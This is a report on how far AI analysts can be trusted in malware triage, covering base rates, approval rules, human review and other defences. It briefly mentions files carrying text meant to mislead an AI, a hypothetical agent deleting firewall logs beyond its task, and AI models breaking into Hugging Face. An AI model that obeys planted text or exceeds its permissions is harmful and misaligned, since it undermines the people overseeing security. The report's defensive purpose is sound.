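These rules send more work to people, and Bianco points out that waiting for review gives an intruder more time. A team can reduce the delay by reviewing unfinished analyses before routine escalations, particularly when text in the file seems to have caused the problem. If a model suddenly refuses several files of a type it normally handles, the provider may have changed its safeguards, or someone may be sending files designed to trigger them.

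## Which decisions may the AI take alone, and which need a person?

An AI analyst can reasonably clear routine files and quarantine single files on its own, but a person should approve any action that could stop an important system or affect many machines at once. Some files should go to deeper analysis even when the AI classifies them as harmless. These limits depend on how rare malware is in the team's queue, how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to undo it.

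### A queue of 10,000 files

Suppose 10,000 files arrive for triage and 100 of them (1%) are malware. The AI analyst runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best-scoring model in the test by Sava and colleagues, and makes mistakes at the rates they measured. On average, it would sort the files like this:

| | Flagged | Escalated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 65 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 100 |
| Harmless | 396 | 228 | 9,276 | 9,900 |
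| Total | 461 | 240 | 9,299 | 10,000 |

Only 65 of the 461 flagged files are malware, so 14% of the flags are correct, compared with 94% in the original test, where half of the files were malware. The share is lower because there are now 99 harmless files for every malicious one, not because the model is worse. It wrongly flags 4% of the 9,900 harmless files, which produces 396 false alarms. Malware also makes up only 5% of the escalated files, compared with 84% in the test.

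The 23 malicious files that were wrongly cleared are nearly a quarter of all the malware that arrived, though they make up only about one in 410 cleared files.

DeepSeek V4 Pro would miss only about three pieces of malware in the same queue, but it would flag or escalate about 6,700 files, compared with about 700 for Gemini. The team would therefore have to examine about 310 more files for each extra piece of malware that DeepSeek caught.

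These figures hold only if the error rates from the test carry over to a real queue, which is doubtful. A change in the base rate doesn't by itself alter recall or specificity, but a company's files may also be easier or harder to judge than the test files. When Zhao and colleagues gave their alert-triage system an unfamiliar dataset, its accuracy at grading risk fell from 93.8% to 72.1%. Further training on 500 examples from the new data raised it only to 81.7%.

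The test was also small. Gemini flagged 12 of 300 harmless files, so its real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Across that range, between 9% and 22% of flags in the queue above would be correct. The share of files that are malware matters even more, because if it were only one in a thousand, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

### What a published precision figure leaves out

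A vendor can report high precision simply because its test contained a lot of malware. In the harder test of Project Ire, Microsoft reported a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.26 and a false-alarm rate of 4%, but not the share of malware among the files. Anyone can work it out from the definition of precision:

P = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Here P is precision, r is recall, f is the share of harmless files that the system flags, and b is the base rate. Rearranging gives:

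b / (1 − b) = Pf / (r(1 − P)) = (0.89 × 0.04) / (0.26 × 0.11) ≈ 1.24

The base rate is therefore about 55%. This assumes that the 4% is a share of the harmless files. It can't be a share of all the files, because the test would then have to contain more malware than files.

In a queue with 1% malware, the same rates would produce 26 correct flags and 396 false alarms, a precision of 6%. Ire's precision, whether 0.89 or 6%, depends on the share of malware in the queue. To predict how many flags will be correct, a team needs the recall, the false-alarm rate and an estimate of that share in its own queue.

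The required false-alarm rate can be very low. Suppose 1% of files are malicious and the AI flags 65% of those. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag at most about one harmless file in 1,400. A test with 300 harmless files is far too small to show that the AI meets this limit.

A team can make the AI's malware alerts more reliable by first using simpler filters to remove known, harmless files, so that a larger share of the remaining files is malicious. But the gain will probably be smaller than that larger share alone would imply, because the harmless files that get past the filters tend to be unusual, and an AI is more likely to flag unusual files.

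### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a file that the AI has cleared costs analyst time, and skipping the review risks a miss. Let p be the probability that the file is malware, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × M. With a review that always catches malware, the cost is R. The review therefore pays when:

p × M > R

The idea behind this rule predates language models. Sava and colleagues trace the practice of letting a classifier decline uncertain cases to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and also cite later work that sets a separate penalty for each kind of error.

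For Gemini's cleared files, p is about 1 in 410, so reviewing all of them is worthwhile if a miss would cost more than about 410 reviews. At 45 minutes per review, the median Kohgadai reported for investigating an alert, the threshold is about 310 hours of work. A ransomware attack could easily cost more than that, while a program that only shows unwanted ads probably wouldn't. If reviewers catch only half of the malware they look at, the threshold doubles to about 820 reviews.

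The same calculation applies to the choice of model. If every flagged or escalated file takes one review, replacing Gemini with DeepSeek is worthwhile when preventing one miss is worth more than about 310 reviews. A team that is willing to review everything Gemini clears should therefore consider changing the model first. Reviewing the files DeepSeek clears as well would be worthwhile only if preventing one miss is worth more than about 1,000 reviews, because those files contain so little malware.

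A team may not have time for every worthwhile review. Reviewing 9,299 cleared files at 45 minutes each would take almost 7,000 hours, or more than three years of one analyst's time. Most teams will have to limit review to the files where p × M is highest.

### Files and alerts that the AI should not clear alone

One in 410 is an average, and some cleared files are riskier than others. Of the malware that Gemini wrongly cleared in the test, 54% was wrapped in a packer, protector or installer, compared with 33% of the harmless files it cleared. In the queue of 10,000, about one in 250 of the wrapped files it cleared would be malware, compared with about one in 600 of the others. A review of a wrapped file is therefore more than twice as likely to find malware.

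A team can turn such differences into escalation triggers, which are conditions that stop the AI from closing a case whatever its verdict. These five are a reasonable start:

- **The file is packed or very large.** The AI may have seen only the wrapper or a small part of the code.
- **The tools disagree.** The AI may judge the code harmless while the sandbox records a connection to an unknown server, or while a few antivirus engines detect the file. The test by Sava and colleagues left out such disputed files, so it gives no error rate for them.
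- **A search failed, found nothing or used incomplete data.** An empty search is almost no evidence that an alert is harmless, as the tests by Tsegai and colleagues showed. Zhao and colleagues found that their system's accuracy fell to 84.2% when an alert lacked three or more important fields.
- **The file shows signs of manipulation.** Sava and colleagues did not test files containing text meant to mislead an AI, so the error rates in the queue don't apply to them.
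- **The case involves a critical system.** The probability of malware may be no higher, but a miss costs more. If a miss on a particular server would cost ten times as much as one on a laptop, a review is worthwhile at a tenth of the probability.

The AI can escalate some files to a sandbox instead of a person. Gemini would clear about 3,070 wrapped files in this queue, of which about 12 would be malware. Sending all 3,070 to analysts would give them more than five times as many files. The team can run the wrapped files in a sandbox first, where the programs may unpack themselves, and send analysts only the files that are still unclear.

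Many systems also report a confidence score, and low confidence is a sensible extra trigger. The design by Zhao and colleagues sends an alert to a general-purpose fallback model or to manual review if confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.6. But that score measures confidence in the category of threat, not in whether an attack is real. Models can also give wrong answers with high confidence, so high confidence should never cancel another trigger.

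A team should let a second AI model add escalations but not cancel them, unless the team has tested that particular pair of models, because one pair may behave differently from another. In the test by Sava and colleagues, GLM 5.2 escalated 103 files, about 62 of which were malware. When Qwen 3.6 27B reviewed those files, it cut the queue to 25 but cleared 22 pieces of malware. Gemma 4 26B also cut the queue to 25 but cleared only one piece of malware.

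A conventional program should check the triggers wherever possible. A model that has misjudged a file may also misjudge whether it needs help.

### Harm from acting on a false alarm

The documented cases of harm from mistaken automatic actions involve conventional security software, not AI analysts. They are still relevant because removing a legitimate file does the same damage whichever system removes it.

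On 30 April 2026, an update to Microsoft's antivirus software, Defender, made it mistake root certificates from DigiCert for malware. Windows uses root certificates to check that websites and signed programs are genuine. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that some administrators found the certificates missing from their systems. According to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, Defender had quarantined them automatically. Removing them could trigger browser warnings, break the checks on signed software and interrupt services across a company.

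Microsoft corrected the error, and a later update reportedly restored the certificates, but people had already reacted to the alarm. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* reports that Defender labelled the supposed threat "severe", which led users to think their systems were infected. According to Notebookcheck, some administrators spent hours tracing failed services to the missing certificates, while others reinstalled the operating system.

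The two certificates were on almost every Windows machine. A team could guard against a similar error by requiring a person's approval before any tool quarantines something that most of the company's machines have had for years. The rule should require approval rather than forbid quarantine, because attackers sometimes tamper with common software.

A few months earlier, on 27 November, Defender had also given repeated false warnings about two standard Windows programs, and the problem may also have stopped webcams from working (York University, *Microsoft Defender False Positive Detections on PowerShell and svchost*, 2025). The testing organisation AV-Comparatives warns in its *False Alarm Test* (2025) that a detection rule that misfires on rare files can later cause a major false alarm if nobody fixes it.

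Undoing a wrong action can take much longer than carrying it out. Reconnecting a quarantined machine may take one click, but the team first has to establish that it is safe. Mechdyne's *Rapid response to security incident*, an IT provider's account of its own work, describes how security software quarantined customers' machines over a file from N-able, which makes tools for managing computers remotely. The file was legitimate, but Mechdyne could not at first be sure that nobody had tampered with it, so it kept the machines offline until N-able confirmed that the detection was a mistake.

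Some actions are reversible only if the team prepares to reverse them. In an older incident, Webroot's *Critical Service Announcement* told customers not to empty the quarantine or uninstall the product, because they would permanently lose the wrongly quarantined files. Computers also had to be online to receive the correction. A team that lets an AI isolate machines should therefore check that isolated machines can still receive instructions from the security software.

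Teams can also reverse an action too quickly. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026) urges extreme care in dismissing a detection as a mistake, because attackers work hard to make malicious files look legitimate. Releasing a file from quarantine clears it, so the same escalation triggers should apply.

### What security agencies recommend

Official guidance supports limited autonomy, with human approval for actions that are consequential or hard to undo. The broadest guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI agents in general, not just those in a security operations centre. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to classify each action by its likely impact,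 the probability of harm and how easily someone can reverse it.

The agencies also want the people who design or operate a system, not the agent, to decide when approval is needed. An uncertain agent should stop and escalate. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high.

Agreement between agents is a limited safeguard because they may share a weakness and make the same mistake. All eight models in the test by Sava and colleagues, for example, had trouble with wrapped files. Comparing agents' verdicts is more useful if any disagreement sends the case to a person.

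The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives more specific advice in separate guidance on using AI for cyber defence, also from May 2026. It recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or change the state of a system, and would limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible".

Isolating a server needs approval under this guidance, but it is less certain whether clearing a file does. The directorate describes a SOC that gradually gains confidence in an AI platform's ability to suppress false positives. Still, a team should not count clearing among the reversible actions. Clearing a file changes nothing on the computer, and an analyst can reopen the case at any time, but nobody is likely to do so.

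Later statements have taken the same approach. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations need clear approval points and should increase AI's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards mature. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice ahead of formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

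According to the technology news site DIGIT, the British advice bases the degree of human involvement on what could happen if the agent does something unexpected. It allows for a middle option between prior approval and no review, in which people watch the agent and can intervene ("on the loop"). For riskier uses, the centre also wants named people or groups to be responsible for what the agent does.

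### Who may decide what

The table below applies these criteria and the cost rule to malware triage. An "important system" is one whose failure would disrupt the business, or whose compromise would give an attacker access to many other systems. Each company will need to adjust the approvals to its own systems and staff.

| Decision | How easily can the team undo it? | Ordinary laptop or user | Important system or administrator |
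|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a file or alert | Easily in theory, but probably nobody will look again | AI alone if no escalation trigger applies | A person approves |
| Quarantine one file | Easily, if the team keeps a copy | AI alone, unless the file is part of Windows or on most machines | A person approves |
| Isolate one machine | Quickly, once the team knows the machine is safe | AI alone under a rule approved in advance; otherwise a person | A person approves |
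| Disable an account | Quickly, but the user can't work in the meantime | AI alone under a rule approved in advance; otherwise a person | A person approves, after checking what depends on the account |
| Block a file or program across the company | The block is easy to lift, but it may disrupt everyone at once | A person approves | A person approves, after a trial on a few machines |

The AI should never permanently delete files, because quarantine stops a malicious file without destroying it. It should not delete logs either, because investigators will need them if the AI is wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

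An AI's flag alone is not enough to justify blocking a program across the company. In the harder test of Project Ire, about one in nine of its flags was wrong. Microsoft considered Ire's case against one piece of malware strong enough for automatic blocking, but that judgment applied to a single file. This restriction is the hardest to accept because a company-wide block can stop malware that is already spreading.

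The software's permissions should enforce these limits. The six agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and has broad access to the files on every computer. When a user asks it to apply an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because nothing prevents it. An AI analyst that may only quarantine single files should have an account that can do nothing else. DIGIT reports that the British centre likewise advises against relying only on written instructions to the model.

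Most organisations seem to be at least this cautious about active responses. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports in *Chapter 3* that only 14% of the security professionals it surveyed let AI take remediation actions in their SOC without a person's involvement, and that 74% were limiting the AI's autonomy until its explanations improved. Better explanations should help people check a verdict, but they don't change the base rate, so a well-explained flag in the queue of 10,000 may still be one of the 396 false alarms.

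### Nights and fast attacks

Human approval is of little use if it comes after the damage. The figures from CrowdStrike and Prophet Security suggest that an intruder can reach other machines before an analyst opens the alert, and there may be nobody on duty overnight.

The solution in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is to approve actions in advance. The agency suggests that AI can carry out several prepared response plans at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people keep control of high-impact decisions. For example, a team could decide during working hours that the AI may isolate an employee's laptop at night, and under what conditions, so that a person approves the rule rather than each case.

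Whether such a rule is sensible depends on the costs of both possible mistakes. Let D be the damage that waiting for a person would allow if the file is malware, and W the cost of a wrong isolation until someone reverses it. Acting immediately pays when:

p × D > (1 − p) × W

In the queue of 10,000, Gemini raises about six false alarms for every correct flag, so isolating a machine is justified only if D is at least six times W. Isolating an accountant's laptop overnight might lose an hour of work the next morning, so it would be worthwhile if waiting could lose more than about six hours. Ransomware could easily do that much damage. For a server that processes orders all night, W could be so large that waking someone is the better choice.

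The team can make automatic action much safer by requiring a second sign of an attack. Suppose a separate tool detects 70% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, and its mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Both would flag about 46 malicious files and four harmless ones, so 92% of the files flagged by both would be malicious. That figure would be lower if both tools got the same files wrong, as they might with wrapped files. Requiring agreement also leaves about 19 of the 65 malicious files the AI flags waiting for a person, so the AI should still alert whoever is on call.

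A rule for night-time isolation should also limit how many machines the AI may isolate before a person has to step in. Without a limit, a faulty update like the one that removed DigiCert's certificates could disconnect the whole company by morning, and an attacker could try to cause the same outage by placing suspicious-looking files on many machines. A real outbreak could reach the limit too. In that case the AI should wake someone immediately, because whether to disconnect a large part of the company is the kind of high-impact decision that the agencies want a person to make.

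## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI analyst's mistakes, but they can't catch a threat it missed in a case they never see. Little is known about how many mistakes they catch in the cases they do see. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how an AI's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions. Security experiments have mostly measured whether AI makes people faster or more accurate on average, not whether people notice when it is wrong.

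### What each kind of review can catch

A company that promises "human review" may mean that people approve actions before the system takes them, supervise the system while it acts by itself, or check a sample of its decisions afterwards.

| Kind of review | What the person does | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Decides before a verdict takes effect | False alarms, before they do harm; misses only if clearing also needs approval | Any miss in a case that the AI may close alone |
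| Supervision | Watches the AI act and can interrupt or reverse it | Actions with visible effects, such as a wrongly disabled account | Misses, because clearing a file has no visible effect; any harm done before the person reacts |
| Sampling | Examines some finished cases later | Misses and false alarms in the sample | Everything outside the sample |

In the example queue of 10,000 files, even a perfect review of everything that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged or escalated would miss the 23 pieces of malware it cleared. Of the three kinds of review, only sampling routinely includes cleared files, and it may not find the missed malware until weeks after it has started running.

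Reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which analysts recognise 90% of the real attacks they review. When they have time for only 12% of the alerts, the system catches 97.1% of attacks and acts on a false alarm 12.6% of the time. When they review everything, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the system catches only 88.5% of attacks because the analysts dismiss a tenth of the real ones. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but any team faces this danger if its reviewers can cancel the AI's flags and never look at what it cleared.

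### Experiments in reverse engineering

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, tested how a language model changes the way people analyse unfamiliar programs. They gave 24 experts and 24 novices two small programs each, with a model's help on one of the two, chosen at random. Participants read the code in a decompiler, without running it, and then explained in writing how the program worked. The researchers marked each explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate".

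With the model, the novices' rate nearly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The experts gained little. The rate depends on speed as well as understanding, so the novices didn't necessarily understand nearly twice as much.

Of the 96 explanations, 20 contained at least one misunderstanding, and half of those came from people working without the model. But three participants described nonexistent security flaws that the model had suggested, and they spent more than three times as long as average on the functions involved. At least one expert recognised and rejected a false report like these, so the experiment shows that people can accept an invented finding, but not how often they do.

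Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better, but names the model supplied showed no such relationship. Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name makes an analyst commit to a view of what the code does. It could also be that people who already understand the code find it easier to name.

The test programs were not malware, had only 26 functions each, and contained no deliberately obscured code. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine later models working alone, five times each. On a seven-point scale, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs. A reviewer can therefore no longer assume they will understand a short program better than the AI.

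Doria and colleagues also found that people reading code kept returning to the same functions, while the strong models jumped around the program and rarely went back. A person's own reading might therefore catch errors that a second pass by the AI would repeat, though the study did not test this.

### Experiments in SOC work

The experiments on SOC work also report benefits. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a 2023 trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, with 149 novice analysts. Those who had the assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft was evaluating its own product, the trial was not blinded, and the results were not peer reviewed. An average gain in accuracy could also hide cases in which the assistant's wrong answers misled analysts.

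The same survey covers a ten-month study of 45 analysts in one organisation who used GPT-4. Of their 3,090 queries, 31% were about understanding commands and 22% about writing or editing text. The analysts seem to have used the model mainly to help with their own investigations, which is very different from reviewing an AI's verdicts.

Mohsin and colleagues came closer to that arrangement in a simulated SOC. Analysts first checked an AI agent's verdicts on phishing emails. Once they trusted the agent, they let it take more actions by itself under their supervision. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%, and an investigation took one hour instead of three. The analysts also reversed the agent's unintended blocks, so supervision did catch visible mistakes. But an AI can reduce false positives by clearing more alerts, including real attacks, so a team would need to know how many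 attacks were missed before calling this an improvement.

### Three claims and their sources

In July 2026, Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* gave a gloomier account, but the papers behind its claims support much weaker conclusions. It reported that security professionals with generative AI did no better than beginners without it and struggled to notice the AI's errors. It also reported that teaching people about AI's risks doesn't remove automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. All three claims come from Raff and colleagues, who cite one paper for the first two and another for the third.

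*I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot* (Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 beginners as they looked for security flaws in small programs. The study excluded anyone with much experience, so its results can't show that professionals do no better than beginners.

The paper supports the second claim, but only for beginners. Twelve participants used language models, and they often could not tell when a model was wrong. One accepted an incorrect conversion of a number into text and based the next step on it. Seven made the opposite mistake and rejected valid answers because they suspected the model had invented them. The interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, so newer models would probably make fewer errors.

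Basque and colleagues compared experts with novices and found that experts with a model had roughly twice the understanding rate of novices without one, which contradicts the first claim.

For the third claim, Raff and colleagues cite Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), *Misplaced Trust*, an experiment in which 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals with the help of machine-learning recommendations. People who knew a lot about machine learning still trusted wrong recommendations. This is a reason to doubt that knowledge is enough, but the abstract describes no training, and neither task resembles security work. So it is unclear whether training would help SOC analysts. A team should probably provide it anyway, but not count on it to make reviewers reliable.

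### Why reviewers miss errors

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from outside security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and similar work act on wrong advice from automated systems and also overlook problems the systems fail to report. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. In malware triage, an analyst makes an error of commission by approving a false alarm, and an error of omission by leaving alone a file the AI wrongly cleared.

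These findings may exaggerate the risk for trained analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at studies in which experts did tasks from their own work. Four found no automation bias, and three found much weaker evidence of it than other studies did. Many of the stronger results came from people who did unfamiliar tasks online and earned more by working quickly. An analyst near the end of a long queue may be more like those people than like the experts, but this is a guess.

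Time pressure and effort probably matter a great deal. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of aviation, medical and military studies, which found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to think about. The evidence from security is thin. Seven of the beginners in the study by Mattei and colleagues blamed time pressure for some of their difficulties, but nobody varied the pressure to measure its effect.

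Fluent explanations can also make a reviewer too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* cites studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easier than solving the problem. Malware verdicts are often hard to check. One expert in Basque and colleagues' experiment admitted "relying a bit too much on the LLM support" and missing important details. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees feared this kind of over-reliance, but a single remark doesn't show how common it is.

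Showing reviewers the AI's verdict first is probably another problem. According to *Trusting the Tool*, people in other fields rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Basque and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Nine of their top ten performers were among the eleven participants who asked the model all their questions about a function the first time they opened it. But these participants mostly asked for summaries and better names, so they still drew their own conclusions. The best analysts may also have needed to revisit functions less often for other reasons.

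Errors are also much rarer in triage than in most experiments. An analyst who checks cleared files may see hundreds of correct verdicts in a row, and it is hard to stay suspicious for that long. None of the security experiments tested the effect of such long runs. Most flags, by contrast, are false alarms when malware is rare, so an analyst may get into the habit of dismissing them.

Reviewers may not learn from their mistakes either. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* describes research on people who decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation. When they took no follow-up action, they sometimes never found out whether the machine had been right, so they learned nothing about when to trust it. Similarly, an analyst who wrongly agrees to clear a file may never find out that it was malicious.

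Over time, analysts may lose the skill that makes their review useful. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI can improve people's immediate results while weakening their ability to work unaided. In a SOC, junior analysts learn what harmless software looks like from routine cases, which are the first ones a team hands to the AI. Nobody appears to have followed SOC analysts long enough to measure the effect. The nearest evidence comes from the study by Mattei and colleagues, in which one beginner got a model to solve an exercise and then could not explain why the solution worked.

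### How to check an AI analyst's work

The best protection against agreeing too readily with the AI is to hide its answer for some cases. An analyst receives the file and the usual tools, but not the AI's verdict or report, and compares the two verdicts only after recording their own. The sample should include cleared files as well as flagged ones, so that being in the sample doesn't reveal the AI's verdict. This method can find malware the AI missed and lets analysts practise on routine cases, but each case takes a full investigation.

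For most other cases, the reviewer has to start from the AI's report. Zeltser's principle that an agent's conclusions are hypotheses to verify is a good starting point, but "verify" needs to mean something specific. Suppose the AI reports that the invoice converter steals passwords saved in the browser. A reviewer could check that claim as follows:

1. Find the tool output that the AI cites, and make sure it really is in the log. If it isn't there, the claim is unproven.
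2. Judge how strong the evidence is. The name of the browser's password file somewhere in the program is a weak sign. Code that could read the file is stronger, and a sandbox record of the program reading it is stronger still.
3. Make sure the evidence came from this program. The AI may have picked up text that one of its own tools printed, or repeated a published report about different malware.
4. Look for tools that crashed or ran out of time. If the sandbox never finished, the AI can't conclude that the converter contacted no servers.
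5. Confirm the claim by a second method. If it rests on the code, the reviewer can look at the program's behaviour, and the other way round.
6. If the claim is wrong, remove it and reconsider every conclusion that depended on it.

A reviewer who has time to check only one claim should choose the one that would change the verdict if it were wrong. When the AI classifies a file as harmless, it is often more useful to check what the AI left out, such as functions it never read or a search it never ran. Defences against debugging, such as packing, do not prove that a file is malware, so the reviewer should question reports that treat them as proof.

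The wording of a task can influence the result. If an analyst asks the AI to explain why a file is malicious, the AI may accept that it is, whereas asking it to describe what the program does leaves the question open. It also helps to ask for innocent explanations and a way to test each one. Wording can influence human reviewers too. A case titled "Confirm false positive" suggests the answer, unlike a neutral title such as "Review this alert".

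Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the AI and an easy way to do so. If approving a verdict takes one click but disagreeing takes a form and a conversation with the manager, the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that some wrong verdicts will stand. Managers can also discourage disagreement unintentionally, for example by judging analysts on how many cases they close.

Analysts should need less justification to escalate a file than to clear one. An analyst who doubts a cleared file should be able to escalate it without giving a reason, because the worst result is some wasted time. Dismissing a flag clears the file, so the analyst should have to record evidence for a harmless explanation. Whenever the team later learns whether a file was malicious, it should tell the analyst, who otherwise can't see whether the judgement was right.

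### What five analysts can review

These checks take time. Suppose a SOC has 700 cases a day to review, about as many as Gemini flags or escalates in the example queue. At ten minutes each, they would take about 117 analyst hours, a full day's work for nearly 15 people. Ten minutes is short compared with Kohgadai's median of 45 minutes per alert.

A team of five has 40 working hours in a day. If it reviews every case, each one gets less than three and a half minutes, or just over two and a half if meetings and urgent incidents take a quarter of the day. That is enough time for an analyst to read the AI's report, but hardly enough to find the evidence in the log and confirm it by a second method. The records would show that a person had approved every case, although few had been properly checked.

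If the team spends ten minutes on every case, it finishes 240 a day and leaves 460. After a five-day week, 2,300 cases are waiting, which is almost ten more days of work.

The team therefore has to decide which cases to review in full. One possible division of the 40 hours is below. It assumes that a sandbox settles half of the 240 escalated files and that 60 of the 461 flags involve important systems.

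| Cases | Number | Analyst hours |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated files that the sandbox did not settle | 120 | 20 |
| Flags on important systems | 60 | 10 |
| Sample examined without seeing the AI's verdict: 40 flagged and 20 cleared files | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 240 | 40 |

At Gemini's rate of one miss in about 410 cleared files, an analyst who checked 20 of them a day would find roughly one miss a month, if they recognised it. Checking only packed or otherwise wrapped files would raise the chance of finding a miss, but the sample would no longer represent everything the AI clears.

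This plan leaves 361 flagged files in quarantine without a review that day, and about 310 of them are harmless. The team can review a file when an employee asks for it back, but each request takes ten minutes, and the plan leaves no time for these requests or for responding to a real attack. If this is too disruptive, the company needs a more accurate AI, better filters in front of it or more analysts. Asking the same five people to approve all 700 cases would only make each review shorter.

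## Which other defences should stand beside the AI?

An AI analyst that reads files needs other defences that use different evidence, such as what a program does when it runs, which servers it contacts and what the user's account allows it to change. These defences must keep working after the AI has cleared a file. Their value depends on whether they catch the files the AI misses, and a second AI model often misses the same ones.

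### What each layer adds

If the invoice converter is malware and the AI analyst has cleared it, seven other measures in a layered defence could still stop the attack or limit the damage.

| Defence | What it adds to a reading of the code | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and reputation | Other organisations' experience with the same file or similar code | The file is new, or its author has changed it |
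| Sandbox run | The program's behaviour, including code that a packer had hidden | The malware waits, or detects the sandbox and does nothing |
| EDR behaviour rules | The program's behaviour on the employee's own computer | The behaviour resembles normal administration, nobody responds to the alert, or the attacker switches the software off |
| List of permitted programs | A block on anything the company has not approved | The attacker misuses an approved program, or someone approves the malware |
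| Network monitoring | Connections to outside servers and to other machines | The traffic looks normal, or nobody monitors that part of the network |
| Limited privileges | A limit on what the program can reach once it runs | Accounts keep rights that they don't need |
| Backups | A way to restore damaged data | The attacker destroys the copies too, or steals the data instead |

Signatures and reputation take almost no effort to check, but they detect some malware much better than others. In *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports, more than 42 antivirus engines detected even the hardest samples of one family, while some samples of another had no detections. A team therefore shouldn't treat a lack of detections as a sign that a file is safe, though these figures come from phones and don't give a rate for Windows programs.

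A list of permitted programs blocks any program that hasn't been approved, so nobody has to recognise it as malware. An unapproved invoice converter, for example, won't start, whatever the AI's verdict. CISA (2024), the US government's cyber security agency, recommends listing what is allowed on systems and networks, because lists of what is forbidden mostly produce an unmanageable amount of noise. But employees keep needing new programs, and if the company uses the AI's verdict to approve them, the list adds no protection against the AI's mistakes.

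CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a three-month exercise that tested most of these layers. CISA's red team simulated an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, and one of them ran two malicious files. A technical control that the team had not known about blocked both files, so the employee's mistake did not give the team access.

The red team then got in through a web server. The account that ran the server had more rights than it needed, which let the team reach shared storage holding 61 private login keys. Two of the accounts these keys unlocked had full control of hundreds of servers. Tighter privileges would have contained the damage even if nobody had noticed the intrusion.

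CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR and had too little protection on the network. Most of its Linux servers could not reach the internet directly, but the red team sent its traffic through an internal relay that anyone could use. One detection did work without anyone recognising malware, when the defenders noticed that an administrator's key was being used to log in to several machines at unusual times and for unusual durations.

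Attackers also try to switch EDR off. ESET's *EDR killers explained* draws on almost 90 tools that criminals use for this purpose. One ransomware group's toolkit targets about 48 security products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GentleKiller Framework Disables Victims' Security Software*. ESET sells one of those products, and the number of tools doesn't show how often they succeed. But a company that installs two endpoint products on the same laptop could lose both at once. Network monitoring runs on other equipment, so it keeps recording. Help Net Security's *EDR killers are now standard equipment in ransomware attacks* notes that attackers gain high privileges before they deploy these tools, so limiting privileges also helps protect the EDR software.

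Backups are useful after everything else has failed, although they can't undo the theft of data. The company's everyday administrator accounts should be unable to change at least one copy, because an intruder may be using one of those accounts.

### Layers need someone to respond

Buying more layers of defence doesn't guarantee a response to an attack. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes two simultaneous CISA exercises that used comparable techniques. Organisation A had several SOCs with different EDR products, and no team could see what the others saw. Analysts received thousands of false alarms, many ranked as more severe than the alerts about the real intrusion. They examined some alerts that the red team had caused, but couldn't work out who owned the system or what it was for, so they closed the alerts as false positives. The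 red team later read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed the attack, and found that nobody had.

At Organisation B, three employees clicked malicious links, and each time the EDR software raised an alert of only medium severity. The SOC isolated the three computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. To continue the exercise, CISA had to ask the organisation's staff to run the red team's program on a machine inside the network. The red team later reached a machine that controlled access to the industrial control network. The program couldn't run there because the machine had no outbound internet access, and the SOC quarantined the machine.

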